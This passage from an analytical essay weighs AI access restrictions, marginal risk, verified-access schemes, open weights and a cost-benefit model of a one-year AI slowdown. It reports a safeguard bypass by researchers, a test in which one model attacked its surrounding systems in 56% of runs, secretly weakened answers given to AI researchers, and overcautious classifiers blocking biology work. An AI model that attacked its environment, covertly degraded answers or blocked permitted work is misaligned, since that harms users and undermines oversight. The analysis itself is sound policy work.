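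The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last decades, far beyond any date in the table. In Gan's model, the response time shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so a halt that long would also need to stop the growth in chips. People who use existing AI would then lose out too, because developers would have fewer chips to run it on.

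## Deciding who may use a finished model

A pause stops developers from building a model, while a restriction on a finished model limits who may use it and for what. The developer has already paid for the training and can still build the next model on schedule, so most of the loss falls on people who can't use this one.

A limit on access can be much more precise than a limit on development. A halt on training keeps a model from cancer laboratories as well as criminals. An access rule can let everyone use the model for tax forms but let only a hospital's security team use it to look for software flaws. The hard part is telling honest users from dishonest ones, because they often ask for the same thing.

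### What a model adds to existing dangers

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for assessing a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. They wrote about models that anyone can download, but their method works for any model. It involves identifying the threat, assessing the existing risk and defences, examining the evidence of added risk, judging how easily new defences could reduce that risk, and stating the assumptions behind the analysis. They note that the method is not a complete guide to release because it leaves out the benefits of releasing a model and the downsides of withholding it. The following calculation includes both, using invented numbers.

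1. *Name the threat.* Say who would do the harm, how, and with what resources. Here, 1,000 criminal groups a year try to break into hospitals' computers.
2. *Establish what existing tools allow.* With search engines and older models, 2% of the groups succeed, and each break-in does $5 million of damage. That comes to $100 million a year.
3. *Estimate what the new model adds.* It would raise the success rate to 5% and the damage to $250 million, so it adds $150 million.
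4. *Count the defences.* If defenders spend a year using the model to find and repair flaws, the success rate falls to 3% and the added damage to $50 million a year.
5. *Subtract the benefits lost.* Honest users would gain $80 million a year from the model, including their consumer surplus. In the first year, withholding it from everyone avoids $150 million of damage and forfeits $80 million of benefits, for a net gain of $70 million. Once defenders have made their repairs, withholding it avoids only $50 million and produces a net loss of $30 million a year.

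Blaming the model for all $250 million would greatly overstate the case for withholding it. The example also shows that the best rule can change within a year, but only if defenders have the model first.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their framework and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, they judged the marginal risk from open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

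The finding about software flaws is now out of date. It depended on the assumptions that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, and that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it said could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Developers now try to give defenders better access by letting them use such models first. In biology, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave would-be attackers no significant advantage over the internet. Anthropic now says its Fable 5 model could give them significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere.

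Häggström's warning against judging each release separately also applies to marginal risk. If ten releases each raise the criminals' success rate by half a percentage point, the rate rises from 2% to 7%. An analyst should therefore compare a new model with the tools available at a fixed earlier date as well as with the latest rival model.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it first needed safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. In the meantime it gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. The independent developer Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting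 Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about. The number fixed would be a better measure of the benefit, because finding a flaw helps nobody until somebody fixes it. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it just by connecting. The maintainers have fixed it, which makes everyone who runs OpenBSD safer, including people who will never have access to Mythos. Restricting access to a model sacrifices much less of its benefit when everyone can share the results, as with a software fix, than when each user needs the model's help directly.

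On 9 June, Anthropic released the next version under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to the existing partners. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, went on general sale. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they find one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said it had made the classifiers overcautious so that it could release the model sooner.

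Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model after learning that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports widespread frustration among security and technology firms.

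Anthropic argued in its defence that the marginal risk was small. It tested weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but this is the right kind of test. If the result is correct, the shutdown barely reduced the risk from the technique Amazon had found, while the public lost the model for 19 days.

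The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also interrupted ordinary programming work more often than before, so honest users faced continuing interruptions to block something that cheaper models could already do.

Anthropic has since found ways to give defenders more help. In August it let business customers scan their own software with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a user can't steer the model towards an attack. In September, the public became able to use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, though not to exploit them. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos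 5.2*, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for access to the newest version.

### How verified access works

People can apply for looser safeguards if the existing ones interrupt their security work. As of October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
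| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals have to show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations applying for the upper levels must attest that they take precautions such as background checks. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton compares the scheme to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. The comparison is good, but it also suggests a limit, since a criminal can use an honest person's identity or work for a respectable firm.

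The rules shut out some people who could put the model to good use. Users on the free plan can't apply at all. An independent researcher can get only the first level, however skilled she is. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. When Mythos 5.1 appeared in September, it was also limited to a set of American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. That excluded hospitals in Kenya, which face many of the same attackers as hospitals in Ohio and probably have less money for other defences.

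### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a similar split within a single model. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public with tight limits on security work. A small group of testers would get its advanced security abilities first, and a programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend them to more defenders.

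OpenAI cited the danger of misuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra itself refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring are meant to catch the rest. OpenAI admitted that these checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them, so outsiders can't tell whether small utilities and hospitals are among them. OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to widen access to those who can pay. Its announcement came before the release, so it includes little about what defenders gained. The only concrete benefit it lists is that Astra found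 two previously unknown flaws during testing, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

Checking users does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own. OpenAI set up a test in which a model could attack the systems around it instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a verified customer with an honest purpose would still be exposed to any such fault the test missed. Safeguards against this danger have to monitor the model as well as the user.

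### What refusals cost honest users

Fable 5's safeguards hurt biologists most, because of the near-total block on biology questions that Pierson criticised. Rerouting those questions to a weaker model brought a swift backlash, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In August Anthropic narrowed the block and measured an 85% fall in the number of biology questions rerouted. Anthropic concedes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development. It defends the original choice by arguing that perfecting the safeguards first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

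That is a reasonable defence, because biologists could go on using the older model and everyone else gained. But Anthropic reported at launch only that safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, which doesn't show whose sessions were interrupted. Suppose biologists account for 30 of every 1,000 sessions, and the classifiers interrupt all of them along with ten of the other 970. The average would be 4%, but the model would be useless for biology. Developers should publish the rate for each profession.

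Comparing Fable with Mythos gives a more direct measure, because they are the same model with different safeguards. On one programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, so the safeguards prevented the model from completing about one in 12 of the tasks it could otherwise do. On a test of scientific research, the gap between the 5.2 versions was only 0.7 percentage points. Neither test measures the effect on a drug developer whose questions all go to another model.

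How much a scientist loses by being denied Mythos depends on how good Opus is. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that most researchers in biology and chemistry have to use its Opus models for now, though a few have joined a new programme for Mythos. On a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. If that gap is typical, a scientist with unrestricted Opus loses little. Withholding Mythos would then also remove little risk unless Opus had strong safeguards, which would themselves hinder scientists' work.

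Some users respond to refusals by leaving. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic loses their business and the public may be no safer.

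Hidden limits are worse than open refusals, which let users apply for access or try another tool. Someone who doesn't know an answer was weakened may publish a wrong result. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5, at its launch, gave some AI researchers deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic produced all of these percentages itself. They measure interruptions and failed tasks, and nobody can convert them into a measure of delays to medicines. A better study would give some laboratories the restricted model and similar laboratories the unrestricted model under supervision, then compare how far each group's projects got in six months.

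### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers and modify it. Kapoor and colleagues write that this lets researchers study a model from the inside, repeat an experiment years later even if the developer has retired the model, and avoid the expense of training. Training Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices.

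Privacy is another benefit of open models. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone, whereas Anthropic by default keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Open models also make their users independent of the developer and its government. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June, a firm running a downloaded model could have kept working.

That independence is also dangerous because nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. The developer can't see how people use them, and users can train away the safeguards. Anthropic revised Fable's safeguards at least three times between June and September, tightening them once and loosening them twice. It could do that only because it controls access to the model. Restricting access first has value because the developer can still publish the weights later, whereas an open release can't be undone.

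An analyst should judge an open model as if its safeguards had been removed, and ask what would happen if the developer kept the weights private. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months, publishing now brings both the benefits and the danger forward by six months. This argument for publishing is sound for a single release, but every developer can make it about the next one, and together they could release almost anything.

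American policy on open weights has been permissive. A report that President Biden ordered in 2023 and the Commerce Department published in July 2024 found too little evidence to justify restricting the weights then available. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models. The European Union's AI Act exempts them from some of its requirements. The 2024 report assessed models much weaker than Mythos or Astra, so its conclusion is poor evidence for releasing the weights of those newer models. The export controls of June 2026 worked at once on a model that its developer could switch off, but no government could switch off a model already on thousands of private computers.

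### Refusing, verifying or waiting

The hospital example shows how the main options compare. Suppose verified access keeps 60% of the benefits, because some honest users can't qualify or don't bother to apply. It still allows 10% of the added damage, because some criminals pass the checks. In the first year, it brings $48 million of benefits and $15 million of damage, for a net gain of $33 million. Suppose too that verified defenders repair as many flaws in a year as they would if everyone had the model.

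| Policy | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | −$70 million | +$30 million | −$40 million |
| Refuse everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Give nobody access for a year, then release | $0 | −$70 million | −$70 million |
| Verified access for a year, then release | +$33 million | +$30 million | +$63 million |
| Verified access for both years | +$33 million | +$43 million | +$76 million |

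Refusing everyone removes all the added risk and all the benefit, though sending users to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, recovers some of the benefit. Delaying access for everyone turns out worst, because defenders repair no flaws and criminals get the model a year later, when the flaws are still there. A delay helps only if defenders have the model in the meantime, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

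In this example, general release beats verified access in the second year only if repairs have cut the added damage from $150 million to below about $36 million. Developers could estimate the real figure by testing every few months how many of the flaws that a new model finds in widely used software remain unrepaired. Their decision to end or keep the restriction would then rest on evidence that outsiders could check.

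Waiting achieves less in biology than in software, because a company can patch millions of computers in a day but nobody can strengthen people's immunity that quickly. Verified access may have to last for years, until vaccines and disease surveillance improve a lot, so it matters much more that scientists can get access quickly. With the same checks, a scheme that approved a university laboratory in two days would keep far more of the benefit than one that took six months.

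For a narrow enough task, supplying results without the model could work better than any option in the table. A company scanning its own software for flaws needs the repairs and loses little if it can't talk to the model that wrote them. Results alone are less useful to a scientist, who often doesn't know what she wants until she has seen the first answer.

Verified access also gives a few companies a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, in an industry where model access has become a competitive advantage. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Published acceptance rates and appeals to somebody outside the company would make mistakes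 easier to find. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be best suited to run large security projects like Glasswing, and such a body could also hear the appeals.

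## A worked assessment of a one-year slowdown

Suppose the United States passes a law that delays every new benefit from AI by one year. People can keep using existing models, but anything better reaches them a year later. Whether the law is worthwhile depends on how large the new benefits would be and how much safer AI would become in the extra year. The inputs to this example are illustrative, and an analyst with better ones should use those instead.

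### What one percentage point is worth

The example has 340 million Americans, a statistical life worth $10 million, and no discounting. On both sides it counts only Americans who are alive now. If the risk of extinction falls by one percentage point, that saves 3.4 million lives on average, worth

0.01 × 340 million × $10 million = $34 trillion,

which is more than the country produces in a year.

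The population figure is close to the 341.8 million that the Census Bureau's *United States* gives for July 2025, but the value of a life is out of date. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) used $9.9 million for 2016 but now uses $14.2 million for 2025. The higher value makes a delay easier to justify, because it raises the worth of the lives saved without changing the benefits measured in dollars.

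New benefits usually build up over several years. Suppose a technology would bring $20 billion in its first year, $60 billion in its second and $100 billion in every year after that. If it arrives a year late, people lose $20 billion in the first year, $40 billion in the second, $40 billion in the third and nothing after that, for a total of $100 billion. If a benefit levels off at L a year, the total loss from a one-year delay is L, no matter how the benefit builds up.

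### Four sizes of benefit

*Everyday help.* If new AI added as much to consumer surplus as all AI did in 2024, $97 billion, the break-even risk reduction would be about 0.003 percentage points, since one point is worth $34 trillion. With the latest surplus estimate from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, $183 billion, and the newer value of a life, it would be 0.004 points. Both surplus estimates leave out what AI companies earn, but Collis calculates that about 93% of the 2024 gain went to consumers, so including the companies' share would barely change the results.

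*Medicine.* *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 3,094,593 deaths in 2025. If new AI would prevent 5% of all deaths, a year's delay would result in about 155,000 deaths that could have been prevented. That is 0.05% of the population, so the break-even is about 0.05 percentage points. This comparison doesn't require dollar values because both sides are measured in lives.

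This is a generous assumption. It amounts to a quarter of all American cancer deaths, and more than six times the number of American lives saved in the earlier middle case for cancer. It also counts all deaths equally, although 57% of the people who died in 2025 were 75 or older. If the patients saved by AI lived another 12 years on average, while the average person lost 40 years to extinction, the break-even in years of life would be only 0.014 points.

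*Output.* American GDP per person was about $89,600 in 2025, according to StatisticsTimes' *GDP per capita of United States*. If new AI raised output by 10%, a year's delay would cost each person about $9,000. At $10 million per life, the delay would have to lower each person's risk of death by 0.09 percentage points to offset that loss, or by 0.06 points with the newer value of a life. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which GDP is 32% larger, it would have to lower the risk by 0.29 points.

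If superintelligence brings rejuvenation, a one-year delay loses much more than one year's benefit, because anyone who dies during the wait misses centuries of life. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would raise remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, and that 2.5% of people die each year until then. If the launch carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, launching now gives each person a 90% chance of reaching the new era. After a year's delay, only 97.5% of people would still be alive, so the chance of success would have to rise to 0.9/0.975, or 92.3%, to leave everyone today equally well off. Counting the extra year that people live before the launch lowers this slightly, so the delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by 2.2 percentage points.

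The actual American death rate is lower. Dividing the deaths that Ahmad and colleagues count by the population gives 0.9%, and at that rate the break-even falls to 0.75 points.

| New benefit | Loss from a year's delay | Break-even risk reduction | With updated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday help worth $97 billion a year | $97 billion | 0.003 points | 0.004 points |
| Medicine that prevents 5% of deaths | 155,000 lives | 0.05 points | 0.05 points |
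| Output 10% higher | $3.1 trillion | 0.09 points | 0.06 points |
| Rejuvenation, with a 10% launch risk | 2.5% of people die before the launch | 2.2 points | 0.75 points |

### What the year buys

This assessment starts from the 10% risk in the survey that Jones cites. If a year of safety work cuts that risk by a tenth, the delay lowers it by one percentage point, to 9%.

This is far more than the first three benefits require. Their total is only 0.14 points, even though it counts some gains twice. Everyday help would have to be worth 350 times the 2024 estimate before losing a year of it outweighed one point of extinction risk.

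The delay would fail the output test only if the value of a statistical life were below $900,000, and the medical test doesn't use that value. This matters because critics can easily object to the value, since nobody could pay $34 trillion.

With Bostrom's inputs, the delay fails the fourth test. The chance of reaching the new era is 90% if people launch now, and 0.975 × 0.91, or 88.7%, if they wait. In his basic model the wait shortens expected life by about 16 years out of 1,260.

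Counting future generations reverses this conclusion. One percentage point of risk is worth 16 years per living person if humanity's later generations count for about 1,650 years of life per person alive today. That equals only 1.2 future people per living person, each with the same 1,400-year life. A longer future strengthens the case for waiting.

The updated death rate also reverses the result, even without counting future people. The chance of reaching the new era after a year's wait becomes 0.991 × 0.91, or 90.2%. That is slightly better than the 90% chance without waiting, but I would not put much weight on so small a difference.

 

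### Which inputs change the answer

The initial risk matters most for the smaller benefits. If safety work always removes a tenth of the risk, the delay is worthwhile when the initial risk is above about 0.03% for everyday help, 0.5% for medicine and 0.9% for output. All three thresholds are well below 10%, but AI that only raised output by 10% might not pose a 10% risk. The threshold for rejuvenation is about 20% with Bostrom's death rate and 8% with the actual one.

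The rate of safety progress is just as important, and nobody has measured it. If the risk starts at 10%, a year's work must remove 22% of it for the delay to pass the rejuvenation test using Bostrom's death rate, or 7.5% using the actual rate. At the rates Bostrom assumes for the burst of progress after AGI arrives, the first year would cut a 10% risk to 5.7%. A delay at that point would pass all four tests, but the same delay a few years earlier might fail the last one.

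Rejuvenation probably requires the same capabilities that make AI dangerous, so the calculation should treat the benefit and the danger as occurring together. Suppose there is a one in three chance that AI becomes powerful enough to stop ageing and carries a 30% risk of extinction. Otherwise it brings only the three smaller benefits and no risk. If AI is powerful, a year's work cuts the risk by three points, from 30% to 27%, when a cut of only 1.7 points would be enough to break even. If AI is weak, the delay forgoes benefits equivalent to at most 0.14 points of risk. Taking both possibilities together, the delay is clearly worthwhile. An analyst who instead weighs the average risk of 10% against rejuvenation will reject the delay on Bostrom's inputs.

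Leakage abroad changes the answer only if it affects the benefits and the dangers differently. The bad case is one in which the danger crosses the border and the benefits don't. If λ is the chance that a rival launches first, and its system is k points riskier than the American one would have been without the delay, the year buys

(1 − λ) × 1 − λ × k

percentage points. With λ at 50% and k at one point, it buys nothing, and the delay fails every test.

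Accounting for the chance that the delay becomes permanent requires a time limit on the losses counted, because without discounting, any yearly loss that lasts forever is infinite. Over the 40 years that the average person has left, the loss from a permanent halt would be up to 40 times the loss from a one-year delay. Even if the halt gave no extra protection, the chance of permanence would have to exceed about 26% to reverse the result of the output test. The rejuvenation case is far more sensitive to this chance. With the actual death rate, waiting adds about 3.5 years to expected life, but a permanent halt would take away more than 1,200, so a 0.3% chance of permanence is enough to cancel the gain.

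The original example assumes a 10% risk, a slowdown that removes a tenth of that risk, and Bostrom's death rate. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Points the year buys | Everyday help | Medicine | Output | Rejuvenation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | pays | pays | pays | fails |
| Risk starts at 20% | 2 | pays | pays | pays | barely pays |
| Risk starts at 1% | 0.1 | pays | pays | barely pays | fails |
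| Risk starts at 0.1% | 0.01 | pays | fails | fails | fails |
| Safety work removes a quarter of the risk | 2.5 | pays | pays | pays | pays |
| Safety work removes a hundredth of the risk | 0.1 | pays | pays | barely pays | fails |
| Actual American death rate | 1 | pays | pays | pays | barely pays |
| 50% chance that a rival launches a system one point riskier | 0 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
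| 3% chance that the delay is permanent | 1 | pays | pays | pays | fails |
| Future generations count | 1 | pays | pays | pays | pays |

### Errors to look for in other assessments

- Counting all of AI's value as lost. A delay to new models leaves people with the $183 billion a year they already get from existing ones.
- Treating a delay as a permanent loss. A one-year delay to a benefit of $97 billion a year costs $97 billion. Multiplying that by 40 years gives $3.9 trillion, which is the loss from a ban.
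- Comparing the best case with the average risk. If the benefit is rejuvenation, the risk should be that of an AI capable of producing it.
- Double counting lives and output. The value of a statistical life already covers what a person would have earned and enjoyed. If AI saves a nurse, an analyst who counts $10 million for her life can't add her future wages.
- Crediting the delay with the whole risk. Removing a 10% risk would save 34 million Americans on average, but cutting it by a tenth saves 3.4 million. Writers who say that a pause "cuts the risk by 10%" should make clear whether they mean one percentage point or ten.
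- Starting from today's risk when the launch is years away. If ordinary research will have lowered the risk from 10% to 8% by the original launch date, only the fall below 8% counts in the delay's favour.
- Counting different people on each side. One point of extinction risk is 3.4 million lives in the United States and 82 million worldwide. An analyst who uses the larger number also has to count what the delay costs people abroad.
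- Discounting only one side. Someone who discounts the later years of a longer life also has to discount the years that extinction would take away.
- Hiding the input that decides the result. For rejuvenation, an author who assumes that a year of safety work removes 5% of the risk will reject the delay, and one who assumes 25% will accept it, with either death rate. Neither has data, so an honest assessment shows both results.
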